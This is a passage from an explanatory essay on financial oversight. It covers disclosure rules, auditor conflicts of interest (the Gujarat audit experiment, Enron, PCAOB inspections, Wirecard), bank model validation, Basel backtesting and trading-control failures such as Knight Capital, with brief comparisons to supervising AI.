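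Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, used data on 160 million card accounts to compare consumer cards with small-business cards, which the US CARD Act of 2009 did not cover. The Act's fee limits cut borrowing costs by 1.6 per cent of the average balance per year, and by more than 5.3 per cent for people with credit scores below 660. On a $2,000 balance, that is about $32 a year for the average borrower and over $100 for a borrower in the low-score group. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks recovered the money through higher interest rates or lent less, and they estimated the total saving at $11.9 billion a year.

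The notice had far less effect. The share of accounts paying the 36-month amount rose by less than one percentage point, and how much people repaid overall did not detectably change.

The fee limit applied to every cardholder, including those who threw their statements away unopened. The notice that larger payments would cost less overall could help only people who read it, had money to spare and then decided to pay more. Disclosure had also failed to control the fees themselves. A 1988 law required card issuers to print them in a standard table, but banks still collected billions, probably because few people choose a card by the penalty for a late payment they do not expect to make.

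One limit of the study is that banks might have changed consumer and business cards differently after the financial crisis even without the law. Another is that it tested one fairly modest notice. A better notice might have done more, but it would have needed a far larger effect to match the fee limits.

### Why did long prospectuses not prevent the 2008 crisis?

Disclosure should in principle work much better when the readers are banks, insurers and pension funds. In the years before 2008, these institutions bought huge quantities of mortgage-backed securities. To make one, a bank pools several thousand home loans and sells claims on the borrowers' repayments. Investors with senior claims are paid first, so they should lose money only if a great many borrowers default.

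Prospectuses for mortgage securities could run to hundreds of pages, with tables of borrowers' credit scores, loan sizes relative to home values, and the share of borrowers who lived in the homes they had bought. Many buyers still relied on the credit rating, a rating agency's short grade for the risk of default. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

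The banks that assembled the mortgage pools had the best information, but they wanted to sell. The rating agencies had the staff and models to examine the loans, but the sellers paid them. Large investors could afford analysts, but a fund manager had little reason to use them. A top-rated security satisfied the fund's investment rules and paid slightly more than a government bond. A manager who spent months studying the loans and then refused to buy would have trailed competitors while house prices kept rising. Home buyers and ordinary savers had neither the means nor much reason to read the documents, even though many would bear the losses.

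Michael Burry, a hedge fund manager in California, read mortgage prospectuses closely and in 2005 began to buy contracts that would pay out if the worst securities defaulted. His investors made large profits. But the few investors who bet against the securities could do little to lower their price, because each pool of mortgages was different, the securities rarely traded, and other buyers kept accepting the ratings.

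Careful reading would not have been enough in any case, because some disclosures were false. *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (Piskorski, Seru and Witkin, 2015) compared what sellers had told investors with other records of the same loans. The sellers had misstated the borrower's stake in the home for 7 to 14 per cent of the loans, and those loans defaulted far more often than similar ones. Large institutions were among the buyers harmed, and they had paid no less for pools containing misdescribed loans.

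Courts eventually held some sellers liable under the 1933 Act. In 2015 a federal judge ordered the banks Nomura and RBS to pay $806 million for falsely describing the loans in securities they had sold to two government-backed mortgage companies between 2005 and 2007. The payment gave the buyers some compensation, but it came far too late to prevent the crisis.

### Who benefits when experts read?

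A small investor in a large listed company benefits when analysts read its accounts, even if she never does, because their trading moves the share price closer to what the earnings justify. Binz and Graham's results suggest that the 1934 Act strengthened this effect. The small investor may still overpay when the market is too enthusiastic, as buyers of new shares did in both of Stigler's periods.

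Experts who read credit card disclosures can't lower a cardholder's late fee unless they persuade a regulator to limit it or a rival bank to compete on it. Otherwise, cardholders have to protect themselves. The CARD Act results suggest that the limit on fees protected people with weak credit, who had the most to gain from protection.

The buyers of mortgage securities were professionals, but they too trusted that somebody else had read the disclosures. That is often reasonable in a busy share market, because a trader who spots an error in the accounts can profit by trading on it, which corrects the price. It was a poor assumption for a rarely traded pool of several thousand home loans, because the rating agency might have been the only outsider to examine the loans, and it did so on behalf of the seller.

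## Do auditors report the truth when the audited firm pays them?

Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, just as the sellers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated those securities. An auditor who needs the client's business may overlook problems the client wants hidden. This is hard to test with company accounts, because outsiders seldom learn the true figures and nearly every listed company hires its own auditor, which leaves no comparison group. The best evidence comes from factories in western India, where researchers could take their own measurements and change who hired the auditor.

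### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator, which can fine the plant or cut off its electricity. Auditors could not work for the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their licence for filing false reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

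Working with the regulator, they divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced repeat visits, called backchecks, to test 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
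- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73 per cent were in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59 per cent over the limit and only 19 per cent in the band. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied.

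The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some false reporting remained, since auditors put 39 per cent of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the backchecks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that could not choose or pay them. So the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

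Plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. Those plants risked the heaviest penalties if auditors reported honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 per cent of cases, compared with under 10 per cent for plants less than 50 per cent over the limit.

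The size of the fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, their estimate shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had bad records and their other samples were also high.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes made auditors more accurate. The researchers introduced them together because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, and auditors who had recently had a surprise backcheck at an old-system plant became more accurate at such plants. These results hint that both pay and backchecks mattered, but neither comparison was randomized. Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to work poorly alone. An auditor who faced no backchecks could take the higher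 fee without reporting more accurately, and one who was not randomly assigned to plants could still win business through a reputation for leniency.

An environmental study is relevant to finance because the auditors have the same conflict of interest. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. The question also arises for software security certificates and for the auditors of AI developers. The comparison is limited because a second engineer can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney a few days later, whereas a company's profit depends partly on judgements, such as how many customers will eventually pay their bills. Financial auditors also need time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in finance might have to last longer than a year.

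The experiment lasted only two years, and backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

### When does a false report pay?

An example with illustrative numbers shows how the changes could affect an auditor's incentives. Suppose a false clean report is worth 30 to an auditor, who saves the cost of measuring and keeps the client. A backcheck always exposes a false report, and an exposed auditor loses future work worth 100. If engineers backcheck one report in five, the expected loss from lying is 20, so the auditor still gains 10 on average.

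| Arrangement | Gain from lying | Chance of a backcheck | Future work at risk | Expected result of lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backchecks | 30 | 0% | 100 | +30 |
| Some backchecks | 30 | 20% | 100 | +10 |
| More backchecks | 30 | 40% | 100 | −10 |
| Some backchecks, more work at risk | 30 | 20% | 200 | −10 |
| Some backchecks, client cannot reward the auditor | 10 | 20% | 100 | −10 |

An auditor profits from lying whenever the gain from the lie exceeds the value of the work at risk multiplied by the chance of a backcheck. A regulator can therefore make lying less profitable by checking more often, giving auditors more to lose, or stopping clients from rewarding them. Raising auditors' pay doesn't discourage lying if nobody checks, because auditors then keep the higher pay whether their reports are true or false.

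Repeated lying is riskier than the table suggests. An auditor who falsifies ten reports, each with a 20 per cent chance of a backcheck, has about an 89 per cent chance of facing at least one. But a real backcheck is less conclusive than the one in the example, because emissions vary from day to day and a single reading may differ from an honest report. The pay formula in Gujarat allowed for this by averaging the differences over nine pollutants.

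The example also assumes that auditors know when they are lying. Duflo and colleagues cite Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, who argue that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. New incentives changed a lot in Gujarat, which suggests that this bias was not the whole problem there. But it may matter more when auditors judge a client's optimistic forecast, because accepting one requires more self-deception than inventing a reading.

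### Enron and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act

Enron, a Houston energy company, hid debts and inflated its profits, partly through partnerships that its finance chief ran. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew its accounting was aggressive and noted that the fees it paid them might reach $100 million a year. They kept Enron as a client, and it went bankrupt that December.

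With annual revenue of about $9 billion, Andersen had far more to lose than Enron could pay it. By the arithmetic above, it should have been strict unless its partners thought exposure very unlikely. But the partners in charge of the Enron audit owed much of their standing to that one client, so leniency could have looked reasonable to them even if it was a terrible risk for the firm. Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents as the investigation approached, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after the firm had stopped auditing public companies. Its collapse left four very large accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four. A regulator would find it hard to make a credible threat to close any of them.

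The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, limited the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. It also required a committee of the company's independent directors, instead of its managers, to choose the auditor. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that registers the auditors of public companies, sets standards for them, inspects their work and can punish them. Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a levy on public companies and securities brokers, and the SEC appoints its board and approves its budget.

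Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors at regular intervals, but Congress did not require this. Gujarat's experience gives some reason to doubt that such a requirement would have been enough, since the state already made plants change auditors and still received invented readings.

The Act therefore left clients with much of their power over auditors, but added PCAOB inspections. These resemble backchecks but are narrower. Inspectors review an auditor's files to see whether it collected enough evidence for its opinion. They do not remeasure the company's profits, so an audit they find deficient may still have approved accurate accounts.

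### What did the Act cost, and did inspections help?

The most disputed part of the Act is Section 404, on internal controls, which are a company's safeguards against error and fraud in its accounts, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. Managers must assess these controls, and at larger companies an outside auditor must examine them too. *The effects of Section 404 of Sarbanes‐Oxley Act of 2002* found that audit fees at large foreign companies listed in the United States rose by an average of 74 per cent in the first year of compliance. Fees rose less at foreign companies that did not yet need the auditor's report on their controls.

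American companies with less than $75 million in publicly traded shares could delay complying with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used this threshold to separate the effect of the rule from everything else that happened to companies after Enron. The rule made reported earnings more conservative, as Congress had intended, but compliance was costly and on balance lowered the market value of small firms. Investors in those firms apparently expected the safeguards to cost more than they would return. The result is weak evidence about large companies, which can spread the fixed costs over far more business. Share prices also exclude benefits to other people, such as greater confidence in the market as a whole.

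Some of the early spending brought little benefit. Accounting Today's *Audit fee increases don't lead to better audit quality, says study* describes research that found no improvement in audits to match the higher fees. In 2007 the PCAOB replaced the standard that had required much of the extra work. The study did not examine whether the new standard worked better, and one of its researchers declined to conclude that the Act's costs exceeded its benefits.

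Evidence on the inspections is more favourable, though not unanimous. By law, the PCAOB must inspect every firm that audits companies registered with the SEC, including foreign firms, but some governments did not allow its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The two groups looked alike before the inspection regime began. Afterwards, auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The difference appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

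This is good evidence, but it isn't experimental, because governments decided which auditors were open to inspection. The benefit may also have spread beyond the American market. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) found in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* that a foreign auditor's first PCAOB inspection improved its work even for clients with no US listing.

Within the United States, earlier studies had generally found little sign that inspections improved audits. Auditors complained that inspectors were often just disagreeing with their professional judgement, which the PCAOB denied. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied audits of companies' internal controls, where the problem was unusually clear. Between 2005 and 2009, auditors reported fewer and fewer serious weaknesses in these controls,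 while giving more clean reports on controls to companies whose accounts turned out to be materially wrong. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to examine this part of the audit more closely.

DeFond and Lennox found that when inspectors reported more deficiencies at an audit firm, the firm later gave more clients bad reports on their internal controls. Some of these clients had errors in their accounts at the time, so the firms were not just criticising everyone to protect themselves. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that the firms did extra work. However, inspectors do not choose audits at random, so a firm could fix the faults they find without improving the rest of its work.

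Inspections of audit firms seem to work more through the regulator's power than through customers' choices, unlike restaurant hygiene grades. DeFond and Lennox cite earlier research that found little evidence of American companies leaving an auditor after a critical inspection report. An auditor is more likely to be dismissed when it gives its client a bad report. Audit firms still have reasons to improve, because the PCAOB can impose heavy penalties and critical findings damage the careers of the auditors responsible.

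### Better audits or a weaker inspector?

Recent inspection results look excellent for the largest American firms. An audit counts as deficient when the inspectors conclude that the auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion on the accounts or the controls. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report these rates for the six largest firms:

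| Firm | Deficient audits, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The years refer to when the inspections took place. Inspectors choose most of the audits they review because those audits look risky, so the rates probably overstate how common deficiencies are among all the firms' audits. This also makes it harder to compare rates over time, since choosing less risky audits would lower the rate even if the auditors did nothing differently.

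Regulators elsewhere have seen no such improvement. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) surveys its members each year about their inspections of firms in the six largest global networks, to which all six American firms belong. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026) reports that in the 2025 survey, members in 52 jurisdictions found at least one problem in 35 per cent of the audits they inspected. The rate fell from 47 per cent in 2014 to 26 per cent in 2022, but has risen every year since.

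The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Countries may select audits differently and set different thresholds for what counts as a problem, and the firms in a network are separate national businesses. The American firms may have improved while others got worse. But the opposite trends make it reasonable to ask whether the American inspector has changed.

It is plausible that the audits got better. Deficiency rates began to fall under the PCAOB's previous chair, Erica Williams, who had pressed the firms hard about their high rates after the pandemic. The PCAOB reported that the rate across all the firms it inspected fell from 46 per cent in 2023 to 39 per cent in 2024. EY attributes its latest result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. BDO's and Grant Thornton's results also improved sharply in 2025, though more lenient inspections could explain that too.

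George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, gives reasons to doubt the Big Four's 2025 inspection results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). He calculates that their combined rate of deficient audits would have been between 14 and 17 per cent in 2025 if the earlier trend had continued. The published rates work out to about 20 deficient audits out of 256, compared with about 50 out of 255 the year before, which is too large a drop to be luck. The PCAOB published a staff study to explain the smaller improvement in 2024, but it offered no such explanation for the larger one in 2025.

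By then the PCAOB had new leaders. *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms* (Ellis, 2026) reports that Williams left in July 2025, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman. The House had passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that part. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) named three new board members and a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who had worked at EY for forty years. EY then had the steepest fall in deficiencies of any Big Four firm. Kramer points out that the SEC's chief accountant is another former EY partner and asks whether both men recused themselves from decisions about the firm, but he offers no evidence that they intervened.

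Kramer also points to the dates on the reports. An audit firm sees a draft of its inspection report and can ask the board to change it, then ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. In 2025 the Big Four's reports all carried the same February date. In 2026 the dates ran from 21 May for Deloitte and KPMG to 22 July for EY. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings, but admits that this is speculation, because the law keeps the process secret.

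The PCAOB's budget seems to be weaker evidence of a decline in its inspections than it first appears. The SEC (2026) approved $362.1 million for 2026, a cut of 9.4 per cent. But in the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget* (2025), the acting chairman said that spending in 2025 was already about 6 per cent below budget, which would make the real reduction nearer 4 per cent. The PCAOB inspected 64 audits at each Big Four firm in 2025, at least as many as in the previous year. If its inspections did become weaker, the likely reason is a change in what it counted as a deficiency or in which audits it chose, rather than a shortage of inspectors.

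On the evidence so far, some of the improvement is probably real, because it began under a demanding board. The further fall in 2025 is harder to accept without an explanation. A second team could check the inspector's work by re-inspecting a random sample of the same audits. Otherwise, outsiders will have to wait to see how many of the companies later correct their accounts.

The PCAOB's role as inspector is still changing. In June 2026 it proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its office for investors' interests (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has also approved a five-year strategy that includes an overhaul of inspections, and a $350 million budget for 2027 that still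 needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

Some changes may strengthen oversight. The PCAOB says its overhaul should help it find bad audits faster. The SEC has also been hiring for a new group to investigate auditors, and National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that the SEC may take over as the main enforcer. Unlike the PCAOB, the SEC does not have to keep its cases secret until they end, so audit firms would gain less by dragging them out.

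### Credit ratings and Wirecard

Rating agencies have much the same conflict of interest as auditors. A 2011 study by John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared two teams inside one agency. One team rated new CDOs, which are securities built from pools of other debts, often including mortgage securities. The other monitored CDOs the agency had already rated. As Duflo and colleagues summarise the study, the monitoring team's judgements were more accurate than those of the more business-minded rating team, and the gap in accuracy predicted which CDOs the agency would later downgrade.

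This is stronger evidence than the wave of downgrades in the financial crisis, which might only show that nobody foresaw the fall in house prices. People at the same agency judged the same kind of product more accurately when they were less involved in the sale. Duflo and colleagues also cite Günter Strobl and Han Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

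In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge for their ratings in advance. This presumably made it harder for a seller to withhold payment over an unwelcome rating, but the seller could still choose a more generous agency next time.

The case of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows that an auditor paid by the firm it audits can fail to carry out even a simple check. EY's German firm approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in Asian bank accounts probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency within days. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY had not obtained confirmation directly from a Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money, relying instead on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate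 international fraud, which may be true, but auditors ask banks to confirm balances because a client's own documents may be false.

Journalists at the Financial Times had begun to question Wirecard's accounts in 2015, and some investors had bet that its shares would fall. In 2019 Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned new bets against the shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. Germany's audit regulator did not punish EY until 2023, when it fined the firm €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

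## Can regulators rely on the models that banks and traders run?

Auditors examine figures that a company has already recorded, but banks also act on forecasts, such as how likely a borrower is to default or how much the bank's traders could lose tomorrow. These forecasts usually come from a model, a computer program that turns data into estimates. The bank builds or buys the model, uses it for important decisions, and must satisfy a government supervisor that it works. This supervision is the closest parallel in finance to Luccioni's proposal for AI, because the supervisor leaves the bank free to research new models but can restrict how the bank uses them.

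### What do US supervisors ask of banks?

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risk of losing money through a faulty or misused model. Bankers know it by the Federal Reserve's reference number, SR 11-7. The two agencies asked each bank to:

- keep an inventory of its models, with the purpose of each
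- have people who had neither built nor used a model check its assumptions, data and results, which bankers call validation
- monitor each model in use and review it at least once a year
- limit each model to uses that its known weaknesses allowed.

Suppose a bank develops a model with data on salaried borrowers, and its lending department later applies it to the self-employed. The inventory should show the new use, and the validators can forbid it until they have tested the model on those borrowers. The validators often work for the same bank, so the agencies wanted them to have enough independence and authority to force changes.

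On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps model inventories, validation and monitoring, but gives banks more freedom to decide how much checking each model needs. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

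The agencies also wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act if a bank manages its models so badly that it breaks the law or becomes unsafe. The legal change is smaller than it sounds, because the agencies had adopted the same principle for all their guidance in 2021. But banks had relied heavily on the earlier guidance, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

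The new guidance covers conventional machine learning, such as a model that scores loan applications. It doesn't cover generative AI, which produces text or images, or agentic AI, which can take actions by itself. The agencies excluded both because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The American Bankers Association welcomed the exclusion. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use these systems.

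The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners. The OCC (2026) advises them to consider what would happen if a system failed, however simple its technology. A basic agent that can start payments may need tighter controls than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists kill switches for misbehaving agents among the controls. The OCC also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes with updates or prompts, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). The framework gives examiners questions to ask about a bank's AI agents, but it places no new duties on banks and sets no specific standard that examiners can enforce.

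### How does the Basel backtest work?

The test for trading models is more mechanical. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards, described it in its *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996). Each day, a bank forecasts a loss that its trading should exceed on only 1 per cent of days. If it forecasts €10 million and loses €12 million, it records an exception. Over 250 trading days, about a year, a correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

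Some years will have more exceptions through bad luck, so the Committee defined three zones: green for up to four exceptions, yellow (now called amber) for five to nine, and red for ten or more.

If daily results are independent, the probability that a correct model has exactly *k* exceptions is C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*), where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. The probability of no exceptions is 0.99^250, or 8.1 per cent, and the probability of four or fewer is 89.2 per cent. A correct model will therefore leave the green zone in 10.8 per cent of years. Over five separate years, the chance that it does so at least once is about 43 per cent.

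The same formula shows how often the test would miss a bad model:

| How often losses really exceed the forecast | Average exceptions a year | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of days (correct model) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.02% |
| 2% of days | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% of days | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

A model that produces exceptions at twice the rate it should still has a 44 per cent chance of a green result. Lowering the limit on exceptions would catch more bad models but also penalise more good ones. The Committee concluded that no single cut-off could avoid both errors, so it created a middle zone where the supervisor first asks the bank for more information.

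The penalty is more capital, the shareholders' money a bank must have available to absorb losses. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank in the green zone multiplies an estimate of its trading risk by 1.5 to get the capital it needs. The multiplier rises to 1.7 at five exceptions and 2.0 at ten, so a bank in the red zone needs a third more capital than one in the green zone for the same estimated risk. The supervisor can also ban the model. If a single trading desk has more than 12 exceptions in a year, it must switch to a standard formula. A day with missing figures counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its result by leaving out a bad day.

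The test has serious weaknesses. It counts exceptions regardless of size, so a loss of twice the forecast counts the same as one of fifty times the forecast. Exceptions also tend to cluster during a crisis, which breaks the assumption that days are independent. And a year of calm markets provides little evidence of how a model would perform in a crash.

### Why did German banks' models understate risk?

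In 2007 new Basel rules let large banks use their own models to calculate the capital they had to hold against loans. The main input was the probability that a borrower would default within a year. A lower estimate reduced the required capital, so the bank could lend more with the same shareholders' money. Supervisors had to approve each model, and banks had to show that they had used it internally for at least three years.

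In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied Germany, where 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved the models gradually. Before they approved the model for a group of loans, the bank already had to report default estimates for those loans, but the estimates did not affect how much capital it had to hold. Behn and colleagues could therefore compare two banks that had lent to the same firm in the same year, only one of which could hold less capital by reporting a low estimate.

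The estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower when required capital depended on them. Correcting the difference would have raised the required capital for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

In every year from 2008 to 2012, through both a recession and a recovery, firms whose loans came under the new approach also defaulted more often than the banks had predicted. The error was largest for the loans that looked safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06 per cent of borrowers would default, and 0.53 per cent did. Banks had to hold €1.90 of capital for each €100 of unsecured lending in this group, but the actual default rate implied €6.10. For all the unsecured lending under the new approach, Behn and colleagues put the shortfall at €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent of the capital required at the time.

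Behn and colleagues think the banks were mainly exploiting their discretion to save capital. The banks charged higher interest on the loans for which they reported lower risk, which suggests they knew those loans were riskier than reported. Banks with little spare capital also understated risk more. But the banks may not have falsified anything. Their estimates for existing loans did not fall noticeably when those loans moved to the new approach, and the largest errors came from loans made after the reform. Those errors could have arisen because firms tend to borrow from whichever bank's model gives them the lowest risk estimate, which leaves each bank with a disproportionate share of the loans it has misjudged. Behn and colleagues can't rule out this explanation. Either way, the banks had less protection against losses than regulators intended.

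The Basel backtest could not catch this because it applies to trading. A similar test would work poorly for loans, because each borrower provides only one result a year, compared with 250 for a trading model. Suppose a bank has 200 borrowers and predicts that 0.06 per cent of them will default each year, when the true rate is 0.53 per cent. At the true rate, the bank would average about one default a year, but would see none in roughly one year in three. A single default would not prove much either, since there would be at least one in about 11 per cent of years even if the bank's prediction were correct.

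German supervisors also had to check hundreds of models one at a time, without seeing the interest rates that revealed that the banks were underestimating risk, whereas Behn and colleagues could pool about 238,000 observations of loans from all 45 banks. The approved models were better than the unapproved ones at telling which borrowers would default, but testing how well a model ranks borrowers will not reveal that all its estimates are too low.

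The daily trading test works much better because the bank commits to a number in advance and the market result is known the next day. The bank can't easily change that result, and anyone with the records can count the exceptions. A supervisor of AI would need similarly frequent and measurable outcomes, which the most serious AI risks may not produce.

### What can examiners inside a bank see?

At the largest US banks, government examiners work on site throughout the year and can read confidential records. In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when the bank's London traders built a very large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts.

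In January the traders' division exceeded its risk limit. JPMorgan then adopted a new model that cut the division's estimated risk by half, bringing it back under the limit. The bank's inquiry later found that employees had run the model by copying data between spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably made the market look half as volatile as it was. JPMorgan's internal reviewers had approved the model under pressure from the division that wanted to use it. The trades lost at least $6.2 billion.

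A US Senate inquiry found that JPMorgan had reported the breach and the new model to the OCC, but that the examiners had not followed up on either. The estimated risk had suddenly halved just after a breach, which should have been a fairly obvious warning. Access to a firm's records is of limited use to regulators if none of their staff have the time or the instinct to question them.

The agencies have since reduced this kind of scrutiny. Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies* reports that staff cuts have left the agencies with fewer experienced examiners, and that the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation have proposed raising the threshold for formal findings against a bank. In October 2025 the OCC said it would stop criticising banks with less than $30 billion in assets solely for how often or how widely they validated their models, according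 to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025).

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Supervisors can act quickly once they know something is wrong. A US bank regulator's temporary order against an unsafe practice takes effect as soon as the bank receives it, and the SEC can suspend trading in a share for up to ten trading days. But automated trading can cause damage before an official has time to contact the right person.

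In November 2010, the SEC therefore adopted the market access rule, which relies on automatic checks. A broker with a direct connection to an exchange must have controls that stop an order from reaching the market if it would breach a preset financial limit or looks like a mistake. The broker must manage these controls itself and review them regularly. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

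Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, showed what could happen without adequate controls. When it installed new trading software in July 2012, a technician forgot to copy the code to one of the eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched that function on.

When the market opened on 1 August, the server began sending a stream of orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, according to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its engineers made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the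 old function there too.

Knight lost more than $460 million, needed an emergency rescue by investors and merged with a rival the following year. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account that received the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could block an order. The SEC fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the market access rule.

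The rule had applied to Knight for about a year by then, so a legal duty to have controls was not enough. The chief executive's certificate did not help either. The SEC found that it mentioned Knight's processes for complying but did not certify that the controls complied.

A control that blocks orders can limit the damage from a mistake nobody predicted. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London, working under similar British rules, meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls automatically blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up had also warned him, but he could dismiss it without reading all the alerts.

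## What did requiring proof before sale do for medicines?

Controls blocked more than half of Citigroup's mistaken order before it reached the market. Premarket approval applies the same idea to whole products. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts that it is safe and effective. Unlike bank supervisors, the FDA also controls research, by deciding whether the company may test the drug on people.

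### From honest labels to proof of safety

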